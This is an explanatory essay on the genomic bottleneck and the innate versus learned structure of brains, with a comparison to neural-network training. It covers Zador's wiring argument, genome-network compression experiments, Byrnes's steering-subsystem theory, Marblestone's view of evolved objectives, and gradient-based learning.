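If evolution stores behaviour as wiring, the wiring has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each nucleotide is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits, which gives a total of about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

The genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, so identifying one takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, the brain has 100 trillion synapses, and specifying the target of each would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's total capacity. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

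The inputs are rough, but no reasonable change to them closes the gap. *Lost in translation* assumes only one bit per synapse, which it describes as implausibly low, and the brain still needs about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. A commenter on the forum post *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* cites an estimate that selection has conserved only about 8 per cent of human DNA across mammals. Counting only that part widens the gap, because it leaves about 60 megabytes.

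The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A table showing which neurons connect to which has 302² entries, or about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome holds about 200 million bits, some 2,000 times as much, which is enough to specify each connection individually.

Zador concludes that in large brains the genome must contain rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. A rule can be far shorter than what it produces. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger adds that growing a brain takes little information compared with describing the finished one, but that nobody can predict the finished brain from that information without growing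 it. An extreme example from computer science is a machine with just five internal states and two symbols that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

But the genome's six billion bits can specify only a tiny fraction of the possible wiring diagrams, and most diagrams have no description shorter than a list of their connections. Any detail in a human brain that doesn't follow from a regular rule must therefore come from accidents of growth or from experience. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone.

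*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) provides some evidence about how much exact wiring matters. It describes a simulation built from a map of a fly larva's brain, in which researchers scrambled which neurons connected to which. They kept the number of connections into and out of each neuron and the total strength of its outgoing ones. The scrambled network amplified activity about as much as the original, and the exact wiring mattered mainly for where signals went. If larger brains are similar, loose statistical rules for wiring could give a brain the right overall activity, but an innate response such as fleeing from a looming shape would need more exact instructions, because signals from the eye have to reach the right muscles.

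Zador suggests that the bottleneck may be useful because it forces evolution to keep general wiring patterns and drop the particulars, as regularisation does in a network. Genome size varies widely between species, and the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, so he reasons that ours could have been much larger. This comparison is weak support. A human genome 40 times larger would still be about 15,000 times too small to list the brain's connections, so the bottleneck would remain. Many pressures unrelated to brains also affect how much DNA a species carries.

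### Why he calls training "supervised evolution"

The wiring of an animal's retina does not depend on its experience, so biologists don't call it learned. But the wiring still reflects facts about the world, because natural selection shaped it over many generations. Zador estimates that evolution has drawn on quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. An animal's own experience is a small part of the data behind its behaviour.

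A network that starts with random weights inherits no wiring, so it must also learn the equivalent of the retina's wiring from its training data. This is why Zador also calls such training "supervised evolution". In slides hosted by Stony Brook University, he writes, "Animal learning is no better than machine learning." On this view, engineers will not find the source of a child's advantage in a special learning method.

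Networks do inherit something from their designers, however. Convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition, apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, a design partly inspired by the visual system. Engineers also often use transfer learning, in which a new network starts from the weights of one trained on a related task. Zador points out that this copies most or all of the weights, whereas an animal passes on only what fits in its genome. He suspects that this limit favours rules that work across many tasks, and suggests that engineers try imposing a similar one.

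### Compressing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues did this in 2024 using two networks. The task network performs a task, such as recognising digits. The genome network is much smaller and only produces the task network's weights. Every unit in the task network has a label made of binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecular markers that help growing nerve fibres find their targets. The genome network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair builds the whole task network.

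The two networks took turns in training:

1. The task network started with random weights and trained briefly on its task.
2. The genome network trained to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels. It was too small to memorise them all, so it could only approximate them.
3. The approximate weights replaced the real ones, and the task network trained again from there.

For handwritten digits, the researchers repeated this cycle 500 times. They wanted a task network that worked well as soon as the genome network built it. They sought a genome *G* that makes *E*₀(*G*) + γ*H*(*G*) small, where *E*₀ is the error before any further training, *H* is the size of the genome, and γ is the weight given to size. In practice, they fixed the size and reduced the error.

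| Task | Weights and thresholds in task network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on each task. The method also worked on video games. After about 3,500-fold compression, a network for *BeamRider* played almost as well from its first game as a trained network did.

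Compression sometimes improved behaviour. In the HalfCheetah simulation, a two-legged body earns reward for moving forward fast. Uncompressed networks often learned to make the body tumble or slide on its back. Networks built from a genome 4.9 times smaller made it run normally, presumably because tumbling and sliding took more information to specify. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed networks did badly at first but then adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn tumbling and sliding.

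Moving an inherited network to a new task gave mixed results. A genome evolved on handwritten digits made learning to recognise clothes slightly slower than starting from random weights. A genome evolved on colour photographs did much better on house numbers, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to about one. This matched the benefit of copying all the weights, although the genome was 92 times smaller. A network that inherited only its first layer from the genome reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when that layer was copied directly. Inheriting only the last two layers was worse than inheriting nothing. Early layers detect simple features that many kinds of image share, while late layers are specific to the original categories.

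To the researchers' surprise, the inherited networks did not learn faster. They started at a higher level of performance, then followed the same learning curve as a random network that had already reached that level. Zador argued in 2019 that animals learn rapidly because of innate structure, but this experiment supports only the part of his argument that innate structure gives a better start.

Shuvaev and colleagues also departed from evolution by training both networks with gradient descent and feeding each generation's learned weights back into the genome. They concede that this feedback resembles Lamarck's discredited theory that parents pass on what they have learned. For images of digits, they also built each pixel's position into its label, so the genome network did not have to learn that neighbouring pixels belong together. Trained networks are compressible anyway, since engineers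 can often delete 90 per cent of the weights with little loss of performance.

The highest compression here was a few thousandfold, while a human genome would need about 600,000-fold compression. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks should compress further, because doubling the number of units adds only one binary digit to each label. That is plausible, but it assumes that the rules needed for a larger brain grow as slowly as the labels do.

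### Later experiments

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version of the design in which the genome specifies a range of likely values for each weight instead of a single fixed value, so each "birth" produces a slightly different network, as in real development.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a genome network to generate the connections between repeated modules. Their network received a stream of zeros and ones and had to classify the sum of the last two digits as odd or even, then the last three, and so on up to 40. For each harder problem, they added a copy of the first module with its internal wiring fixed. Training the connections between modules directly requires a separate weight for every pair of neurons in adjoining modules, or 6,400 for each added module of 80 neurons. A small genome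 network with three layers of 16 units could generate all of these connections, and its size hardly changed as the problems got harder.

The connections it generated were similar from one module to the next, whereas directly trained ones had nothing in common. The generated networks also withstood random disturbance better when the modules were small. This supports Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours reusable patterns. However, it doesn't test skill at birth, because the network's output connections still had to be trained on the task.

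*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* reports an experiment without the Lamarckian shortcut. Each network inherited the weights its parent had started with, not the ones its parent had learned, with some random changes. It then practised a task and bred according to how well it did after practice. After 2,000 generations, newborn networks could balance a pole for about 5 time steps out of 1,000, no better than random ones. On another task, learning the attributes of items such as birds and fish, evolution also gave no skill at birth but made learning much faster. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for a network with no evolutionary history.

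Shuvaev and colleagues found innate skill but no faster learning, while the later experiment found the opposite. The results probably differ because Shuvaev and colleagues scored the networks before practice, whereas the later experiment scored them only afterwards. Animals have to survive infancy and become competent adults, so selection acts on both early and later performance. Where parents protect their young, early mistakes are less dangerous, and selection should shift toward learning ability. This would help to explain why human babies are so helpless, although neither experiment modelled parental care. The later experiment also let each network inherit every weight, so it did not test whether faster learning would survive a narrow bottleneck.

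### Inherited knowledge or inherited learning

If the genome can hold almost none of the information in an adult brain, it may instead hold mostly a way of acquiring that information. One commenter on *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* calculates that at least 99.999 per cent of the information comes from the environment or builds up during development, and concludes that genes mainly determine what to learn and how. Zador's own example of a simple rule that specifies a complicated network, "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", is an instruction to learn.

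Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as one thing. He thinks the cortex and certain other regions produce nothing useful at first and learn everything they do, while the brainstem and hypothalamus, which are deeper and older, work from birth. Several of Zador's examples fit this division. Byrnes points out that mice have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The mouse's innate response to a looming shape is therefore good evidence of inherited wiring in the brainstem but no evidence of it in the cortex. Place cells and the preference for faces are harder for Byrnes to explain, because the hippocampus and the brain's specialised face area are among the regions he thinks learn from scratch. He would have to say that these regions learn very fast, or that the innate part of the behaviour comes from somewhere else.

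The genome's size limits the total amount of inherited information but doesn't determine how that information divides between skills and learning rules, so the evidence to settle this disagreement has to come from studying particular brain regions and behaviours. The genome network that produced 94 per cent accuracy on digits had 1,973 adjustable numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at the usual 32 bits each. A genome of 0.75 gigabytes could hold about 95,000 such networks. Even after allowing for everything else that genes do, that leaves room for many innate abilities alongside a learning algorithm.

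*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* makes a stronger case for the learning view. It argues that genes can't wire up a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, because people learn that concept and the genome can't locate in advance the connections that will encode it. The argument doesn't cover sights, sounds and smells, which enter the brain through channels that genes lay down, but it does limit innate knowledge of abstract ideas, where human thought differs most from that of other animals.

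Skill and learning are also hard to separate in practice. Shuvaev and colleagues list a monkey's fear of snakes among the abilities present soon after birth. A commenter on the forum post says humans are predisposed to recognise snakes and to learn to fear them, often after seeing an adult's alarm just once. If that is right, people inherit both a detector for a certain shape and a rule for when to attach fear to it, so neither "innate" nor "learned" fully describes the result. Zador says much the same about place cells. He and Byrnes agree that genes encode both wiring and learning rules, but disagree about how much useful wiring the cortex has at birth.

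### Does a matching machine need a brain's structure?

Zador ended the 2019 paper by arguing that what people call general intelligence is so closely tailored to human abilities that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it." He compared this to flight, where an aeroplane is faster than a bird and goes farther but can't swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. He wrote that networks at the time could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that merely scaling up existing methods seemed unlikely to produce even the intelligence of a mouse. He recommended aiming for mouse-level intelligence first, because humans evolved from other mammals so quickly that language and reason might then be a fairly small further step.

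The prediction has failed for language and reasoning, where models now far surpass a four-year-old. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a collection based on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that language models perform at or above human level on diverse language tasks. These models learned mostly by predicting text, with far more computing power than before and no map of the brain's wiring. One contributor, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, calls their reasoning rudimentary, but that assessment is now out of date.

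A defender could reply that language models are brain-like because they consist of simple connected units that learn. In his statement in the collection, Zador describes the history of AI as one of borrowing ideas from neuroscience. But the 2019 paper predicted that engineers would have to adopt more of the brain's design principles. If the few principles that networks already had were enough for language and reasoning, the prediction was wrong about those abilities.

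Zador now emphasises other gaps between AI and animals. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while the processors used for AI need thousands. Simple animals look after themselves for years, and creatures from ants to octopuses move and handle objects far better than robots do. These comparisons are fairer to the original claim, which was partly about animals' bodily skills. But a gap in performance doesn't show that brain-like structure would close it. Robots have also had much less data to learn from than language models, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

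That writing is a product of human brains, and it gave language models a kind of inheritance that the 2019 paper did not consider. Zador's description of training as supervised evolution has therefore held up better than his prediction. A network with little built-in structure did need vast amounts of data to make up for having no evolutionary history, but when engineers supplied the data, the network gained abilities that he expected to require a more brain-like design. It also became fluent in language well before it could match a mouse's agility, which is the opposite of the order in animals.

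## The view that a simple learning algorithm is steered by evolved rewards

Zador thinks evolution's main achievement was wiring. Other researchers think evolution, without any plan, found a general learning procedure that people could eventually write down. In their view, evolution also produced many inborn signals that determine what each species uses the procedure to learn. If they are right, most of the tinkering that Jacob described went into the signals.

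### One circuit repeated across the cortex

The idea, which neuroscientists call cortical uniformity, goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, and found that neurons stacked one above another tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. In 1978 he proposed that such small vertical units repeat throughout the neocortex and all carry out the same basic operation. On this proposal, an area is visual or auditory because of where its inputs come from and where its outputs go.

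Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* extended this idea to the whole brain. A universal learning machine starts with a prior over possible models of the world, a utility function that says which outcomes are good, and a learning algorithm that keeps revising the machine's program as data arrive. Cannell expects the prior to contain very little information compared with what the machine eventually learns. An infant machine would contain a small amount of learning code and a huge, nearly empty store. He also gives the brain a rough initial layout and a few simple innate circuits, which he compares to a computer's operating system.

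Cannell argues against evolved modularity, the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's view that the mind is "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs" for jobs such as recognising faces and choosing mates. He argues that a blind search finds short programs far more easily than long ones. A learner built from repeated modules can also grow with few new genetic instructions. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, but the instructions for growing it may be no longer than those for a much smaller area.

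Defenders of modularity point out that specialised areas are found in consistent places across brains, and that damage to one of them can remove a single ability, such as recognising faces. A general learner could show the same pattern, so these observations don't settle whether the specialisation is built in or learned. The area that receives fibres from the eyes would become visual in every brain, and damage to a trained area would destroy what it had learned.

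The word "universal" is harder to defend. Cannell compares the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can compute anything computable given enough time and memory, and notes that a brain's failure to learn something in practice would not refute the comparison. But then we cannot use universality to predict what a brain will learn quickly, which matters most to an animal because its life is short.

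### Learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes also proposes a general learner, but he gives the innate part of the brain a much larger role. His learning subsystem includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions and learning from reward. He thinks these regions learn from scratch, and in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* he estimates that they make up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. His steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

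In a brain that learns from scratch, the genome still supplies the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns at each age. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would fit his definition of learning from scratch. He doesn't believe there are that many, because he accepts cortical uniformity. Someone who doubts uniformity could therefore accept that the cortex learns from scratch and still deny that its learning is simple.

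One of Byrnes's arguments for learning from scratch concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations before passing them on. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Byrnes thinks that at a small scale, which cell receives which signals is random, partly because the genome is too small to specify it. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in how their corresponding cells are connected. If the mixing is random, evolution cannot have prepared the next layer of neurons to use the results, so that layer has to learn. The argument is good for circuits with such a mixing layer, but many areas of the cortex don't have one.

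Byrnes describes the steering subsystem as "business logic", a programmer's term for code that carries out specific practical requirements, such as attaching a certain form to a California tax return. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* gives biological counterparts: a cold animal gets goosebumps, and an underfed one feels hungry, rewards its cortex for finding food and becomes less fertile. Byrnes expects there to be hundreds of neuron groups that carry out rules like these, or perhaps a few thousand. Some adjust with experience, but only narrowly. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus works like a counter, strengthening as the animal wins fights and making it more aggressive, but a larger version of the circuit would not make the mouse cleverer.

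Many of these groups send training signals to the learning subsystem. A human brainstem might reward gaining status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so similar learning algorithms would acquire very different skills. The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing to send such signals. Mammals process vision both in the cortex and in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem. Byrnes thinks this duplication is necessary because the genome can attach an inborn reaction only to a detector whose location in the brain it controls, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited the duplication as an example of clumsy design.

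*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among the hypothesis's probable supporters, and Cosmides, Tooby and the psychologist Steven Pinker among its probable opponents. Byrnes admits that most neuroscientists have never framed the question in these terms.

### The genome as training code

Based on this division, Byrnes compares the genome to code written by engineers and a lifetime to a training run. His example in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. Like an adult's mind, the trained program has skills that appear nowhere in the code that existed before training.

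The folder also contains the reward function, the code that turns events in the game into points. The comparison therefore covers both subsystems, since the genome specifies a learner and the rewards that train it. Neither is enough alone. Byrnes says that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. For the same reason, he thinks that a human desire for friendship or justice must ultimately come from inborn rewards, as hunger does.

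On Zador's view, the folder would also contain partly trained weights for the cortex, and people who describe evolution as "pretraining" agree. The comparison is weakest for growth. Engineers run their code on finished computers, but a genome also has to build the brain, which is already active and changing while its parts are still forming. That makes it hard to say where setting up the learner ends and training begins.

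### How inborn circuits could reward learned ideas

A person who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels shame. The feeling seems to depend on inborn circuits, but no gene could specify a detector for scientists. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, after the philosophical question of how symbols connect to what they stand for. He proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, solve it. He places them mainly in the striatum and parts of the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions.

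The physicist and neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains the mechanism with a spider in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. It works as follows:

1. Something small and dark skitters toward a child. The superior colliculus detects the movement, and an inborn circuit makes the child flinch.
2. A predictor receives signals from many neurons in the cortex. Its training target is the flinch signal, and it learns to produce that signal a fraction of a second early.
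3. Connections from cortical neurons that help to forecast the flinch grow stronger, and unhelpful ones fade.
4. By now the cortex has learned a concept of spiders from ordinary experience. The neurons for that concept are active just before many flinches, so the predictor comes to rely on them.
5. The same neurons become active when someone says that there is a spider on the child's back. The predictor responds, and the child shudders without having seen anything.

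A simplified calculation shows how the predictor can find the right neurons without anyone labeling them. Suppose it has two inputs, one active when the child thinks of a spider and the other when the child is in the kitchen. Both weights start at zero. After each event, every active input's weight changes by half the difference between the actual flinch (1 or 0) and the predicted one. When a spider appears in the kitchen and the child flinches, both weights rise to 0.5. The child then visits the kitchen without meeting a spider. The prediction is 0.5 but the child doesn't flinch, so the kitchen weight falls to 0.25. After both events happen again, the weights are about 0.63 for the spider and 0.19 for the kitchen, and with further repetition they approach 1 and 0.

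In *intro to brain like agi safety 6 big picture of motivation*, Byrnes combines hundreds or thousands of these predictors into what he calls a scorecard. Any thought, even a new one, produces a set of forecasts in a fixed format, such as how likely it is to lead to something sweet, to crying or to goosebumps. Inborn circuits can use those forecasts because the genome settled in advance what each one refers to. The circuits then produce an overall judgement of good or bad, which Byrnes calls valence. A thought with high valence persists and can guide action, while one with low valence is replaced by another.

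One of the predictors forecasts valence. When the steering subsystem has no better information, it uses that forecast, which is how a person can stay motivated during a long walk to a restaurant. At other times it overrides the forecast. In an experiment Byrnes cites, rats learned that a cue meant a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and came to avoid the cue. When the experimenters later made the rats short of salt, they approached the cue eagerly, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it. Byrnes proposes that the valence predictor still forecast something bad, but another predictor forecast salt, and an inborn circuit combined the forecast of salt with the body's deficiency.

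The experiment is strong evidence that rats store more about a cue than whether it was good or bad. It is weaker evidence for Thought Assessors in particular, because a rat that remembered the taste and judged it afresh would behave the same way.

### Laughter as a worked example

Byrnes applies the scheme in most detail in *A Theory of Laughter*. He accepts an old theory that laughter evolved as a signal of play. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing with one another, and a signal that the fight isn't serious makes injury less likely. Dogs signal play by bowing, and rats by chirping at a pitch too high for people to hear. Byrnes proposes that an inborn circuit could trigger laughter when there is some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety.

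Tickling fits the rule. An unexpected touch on a vulnerable spot such as the neck sets off a startle reaction, while the company of a trusted person is evidence of safety. People can't tickle themselves because their own movements don't surprise them. If the tickling becomes too intense, the evidence of danger outweighs the evidence of safety, and the person being tickled pushes the hand away.

An adult can laugh at a remark without facing physical danger because, over the years, the predictors have learned which thoughts come before a racing heart and which come before calm. An embarrassing topic can now trigger the signal of danger, while friendly company triggers the signal of safety. The inborn rule is the same as in infancy, and it needs no concept of embarrassment. This would also explain why so little laughter follows jokes. When the psychologist Robert Provine's assistants listened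 to people talking in public, they judged only 10 to 20 per cent of the comments just before laughter even remotely humorous.

Byrnes suggests that someone hearing a joke switches quickly between seeing a situation as alarming and seeing it as harmless. Thoughts can change several times a second, while bodily arousal takes perhaps a second or two to fade, so the arousal is still present when the situation seems harmless.

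Rats still played much as others do after researchers removed their cortex, which suggests that the circuits for play lie deeper in the brain. Byrnes could not find measurements of whether those rats also gave their laughing chirps. He also has not found the circuit that applies his rule. Destroying one small cluster of cells in the hypothalamus reduced rodent laughter more than tenfold, but other experiments suggest that this cluster deals with defence. Marblestone writes in the magazine Asterisk that researchers have already found such circuits in tickled rats. A 2023 experiment did locate a part of the midbrain involved in laughter, but no one has yet identified the cells that would weigh danger against safety.

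The theory has changed in response to evidence at least once. Byrnes originally included a third condition, that inborn circuits must detect the presence of other people, because Provine had found laughter about 30 times as common in social settings as in solitary ones. Byrnes dropped it after concluding that it wrongly implied that autistic people would never laugh. He also admits that he can explain away many counterexamples by adding exceptions, such as anger suppressing laughter. This will remain a weakness until someone finds the neurons involved.

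Birdsong provides better physiological evidence that learned information can affect a reward. A young songbird memorises an adult's song, then practises thousands of times. According to Marblestone, its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or strays from it. These error signals stop when the bird sings to a potential mate. Genes can't specify the particular song the bird heard, so the reward has to depend on a memory as well as on an inborn tendency to copy. Byrnes's theory requires this kind of combination, though birdsong doesn't show that the brain uses the same arrangement for shame or friendship.

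### Marblestone's version: the richness is in the objectives

Marblestone had reached a related view before he read Byrnes. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording noted that machine learning had concentrated on one principle, optimising a function, while neuroscience had catalogued a wide variety of brain areas and cell types. They proposed that the brain also optimises, but that its objectives differ from area to area and change as the animal develops.

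In the interview with Patel, Marblestone explains the same idea by comparison with AI systems, for which engineers choose an architecture, a learning rule and an objective. Engineers have put great effort into the first two and usually settle for a mathematically simple objective, such as predicting the next word. He has what he calls a personal hunch that evolution did the opposite and produced complex objectives, equivalent to "a lot of Python code", that train each part of the brain on the right things at the right age.

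A 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which Marblestone's essay describes, shows how a few inborn signals could form such a curriculum. The model starts with a simple detector for events in which one moving thing causes another to move. In a baby's surroundings, the thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the detector provides rough labels from which the system can learn what hands look like, without the genome having to describe one. People also tend to look at what their hands are doing, so once an inborn face detector has found the eyes, the system can use the hand's position as a label for learning which way a person is looking. A baby that can follow a gaze can then learn from what adults attend to.

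Byrnes and Marblestone agree about most of this but emphasise different causes of human ability. Marblestone thinks the objectives may be the main reason people learn so much from so little. Byrnes thinks flexible intelligence requires above all a very large learning subsystem. His evidence is the share of the brain taken up by the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum. That share is 87 per cent in humans, 79 in chimpanzees, 77 in some parrots, 51 in chickens, 45 in crocodiles and 22 in frogs.

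These percentages rise with what people usually regard as intelligence, but they don't show why. The human figure is eight percentage points higher than the chimpanzee figure, whereas human brains are about three times as large, so absolute size may matter more than the percentage. Neither measure rules out a change in rewards during the same period of evolution.

Byrnes thinks that some inborn drives are necessary for general intelligence. He suggests curiosity, at least early in life, and perhaps an attraction to human faces and speech, since a learner driven only by curiosity might spend its life studying the shapes of clouds. He regards most other drives as optional, citing high-functioning psychopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but still understand the world well. This example shows that people can be intelligent without being kind, but it can't show how few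 drives would be enough, because such people still grew up with most human drives and learned from a culture that other people had built.

### What rerouted senses show

The ferret experiments by Mriganka Sur's team are the best-known evidence for cortical uniformity. The researchers sent visual signals to the auditory cortex by removing the normal input to the relay station that passes sound signals there. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the relay instead. To learn what the animals experienced, the team rewired one side of the brain and taught the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. During training, the lights reached only the normal side. When a light later reached the rewired side, the ferrets generally went to the spout for light.

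Cannell concludes that auditory cortex can become visual cortex simply by receiving visual data. He also cites blind people who have learned to find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that they process those echoes largely in areas that normally handle vision.

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed ten classic studies of this kind and argued that none shows an area acquiring a fundamentally new function. They think that experience strengthens or uncovers abilities and connections that were already there. For example, when Makin's team temporarily numbed a finger in healthy volunteers, they found that its area of the cortex had been processing signals from the other fingers all along. So when that area responds to the neighbouring fingers after someone loses a finger, they need not have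 taken it over. In cats born deaf, the auditory cortex responds to sound as soon as the animals receive a hearing implant, even though it seems to have switched to vision.

This criticism damages the claim that any piece of cortex can learn anything. Echolocation and sight both require working out where objects are, so an area suited to spatial problems might handle either. Hearing and vision also both require finding patterns in signals from an orderly sheet of receptors. A more demanding test would be to give sensory input to an area that plans movements, or to train a visual area on grammar.

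The criticism is less damaging to the idea of a shared learning rule. Two areas could change their synapses by the same rule and still differ in what they can learn, because they start with different connections. The latent abilities that Makin and Krakauer describe could come from those starting connections, and their review doesn't test whether the rule itself varies.

Anatomy also limits how uniform the cortex can be. Some regions have three layers of cells, most have six, and the visual cortex of primates has more. One widely used map divides the human cortex into 180 distinguishable areas, which differ in thickness, cell shape and long-range connections. Byrnes compares these differences to settings that engineers vary within one kind of network. He points out that three-layered cortex changes into six-layered cortex by gradual steps, whereas nobody could gradually turn a sorting program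 into an unrelated program while keeping it useful at every stage. The two types of cortex are therefore unlikely to run completely separate algorithms. This argument doesn't settle how much the settings matter. If a general learner fails with the wrong settings, much of its success depends on the process that set them.

### Cell types and dopamine neurons

If evolution put a general learner in one part of the brain and a long list of special rules in another, the second part should contain more kinds of cell. Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who sorted cells from across the mouse brain into types by which genes were active in them and mapped each type's location. A disproportionate number of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, although the cortex is much larger.

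The finding fits the prediction well, but other explanations are possible. These regions also control breathing, heart rate, temperature and sleep, which would need specialised cells even if the regions did not train the cortex. The number of cell types is also an imperfect measure of inherited information, because evolution could store a great deal of information in the pattern of connections among a few types.

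More direct evidence comes from experiments that trace particular circuits. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase the animal's interest in company after a separation. Other laboratories have found groups of hypothalamic cells for aggression, parenting and mating. Mice therefore have inborn circuits for social drives. There is much less research on how such circuits would become linked to learned ideas, which is the part of the theory that matters most for humans.

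The training signals are easier to see in fruit flies, which learn which smells to approach or avoid in a structure called the mushroom body. About 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to it, each kind to its own compartments. Together, these signals carry information about various combinations of the fly's internal state and external events. This is evidently richer than the single reward number used in textbook reinforcement learning. Byrnes and Marblestone see it as a simple version of a system with many predictors, each with its own teaching signal. However, flies and humans diverged hundreds of millions of years ago, and 20 signals in a fly do not establish that a person has hundreds or thousands.

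### Does this count as an explicit algorithm?

An explicit algorithm is a procedure that can be stated compactly and explains why the system succeeds. A simple learner with hundreds of hand-crafted rewards clearly meets part of that definition, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it meets the rest.

One argument that the brain's learning is an explicit algorithm is that people discovered quantum mechanics, even though nothing in our ancestors' surroundings rewarded understanding it. Byrnes can see how a learner might get there from broad principles, such as that patterns recur and that things are often made of other things, but not how a collection of special-purpose parts would. On this account, the rewards determine which subjects a person takes up, and the learning algorithm explains why the person can master them. Engineers already make the same distinction. The same learning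 program can become good at chess or Go depending on the rewards and data it receives, and engineers still call it an algorithm.

The case for saying no is that a general learner might achieve very little without the right rewards. If babies would never learn language without inborn signals that draw them to voices and faces at the right age, then describing the learner alone only partly explains their success. A full explanation would also have to list the signals, and that list can't be shortened much because each signal is there for its own historical reason. Marblestone's view leads in this direction, since the learning algorithm explains less of human ability as the objectives explain more.

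The genome has room for such a list of inborn signals. If each of 1,000 signals took as much space as the digit-recognising genome network that Shuvaev and colleagues built, together they would fill about 1 per cent of the genome. But 1,000 signals would not make a short procedure, and engineers who needed all of them would have a lot to rediscover.

The answer therefore depends on how much a learner could still do without some of its reward signals. If a learner with curiosity and a few other drives could acquire most human skills, the explicit algorithm would explain general intelligence, and the remaining signals would explain why people care about status and squirrels about nuts. If removing each signal took away a large part of what the learner could do, opportunistic tuning would account for much of its ability. Nobody can do that experiment on children, but engineers can run a version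 of it by training the same network with richer and poorer objectives.

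## How trial-and-error tuning compares with gradient descent

A learner can improve by changing its connection weights at random and keeping the changes that help. Gradient descent instead calculates the slope of the objective with respect to every weight and adjusts each one accordingly. Both procedures can be written in a line or two, so both are algorithms. But gradient descent gives the learner more information from each trial, and in a large network the difference can be enormous.

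### Why small improvements follow the gradient

Suppose a network has weights *w* and a loss *L* that learning should reduce. Write *g* for the gradient and δ for a small change to the weights. The loss then changes by roughly

*L*(*w* + δ) − *L*(*w*) ≈ *g* · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

The slope term, *g* · δ, multiplies each weight's slope by the change in that weight and adds up the results. In the curvature term, the matrix *H* records how the slopes change as the weights move. Making δ ten times smaller makes the slope term ten times smaller and the curvature term a hundred times smaller, so for small enough steps the slope term determines whether the loss rises or falls. The loss then falls only if *g* · δ is negative, meaning the step points at least partly downhill.

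For example, a loss might have slopes of 3 and 4 with respect to two weights. If a learner lowers the first weight by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.05, the loss changes by about −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so it falls even though the second weight moved the wrong way. The cosine of the angle between this step and the direction of steepest descent is 0.18, where 1 means straight downhill and 0 means a right angle.

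In 2023 the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Konrad Kording applied this reasoning to brains. Any rule for changing synapses that reliably improves behaviour by small steps must correlate with the gradient, whether or not the brain computes one. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, stress that this holds even for rules called gradient-free. The exception is where the slope is close to zero and the landscape curves downward, because the curvature can then make a random step helpful. They expect random changes to a partly trained network to usually do harm.

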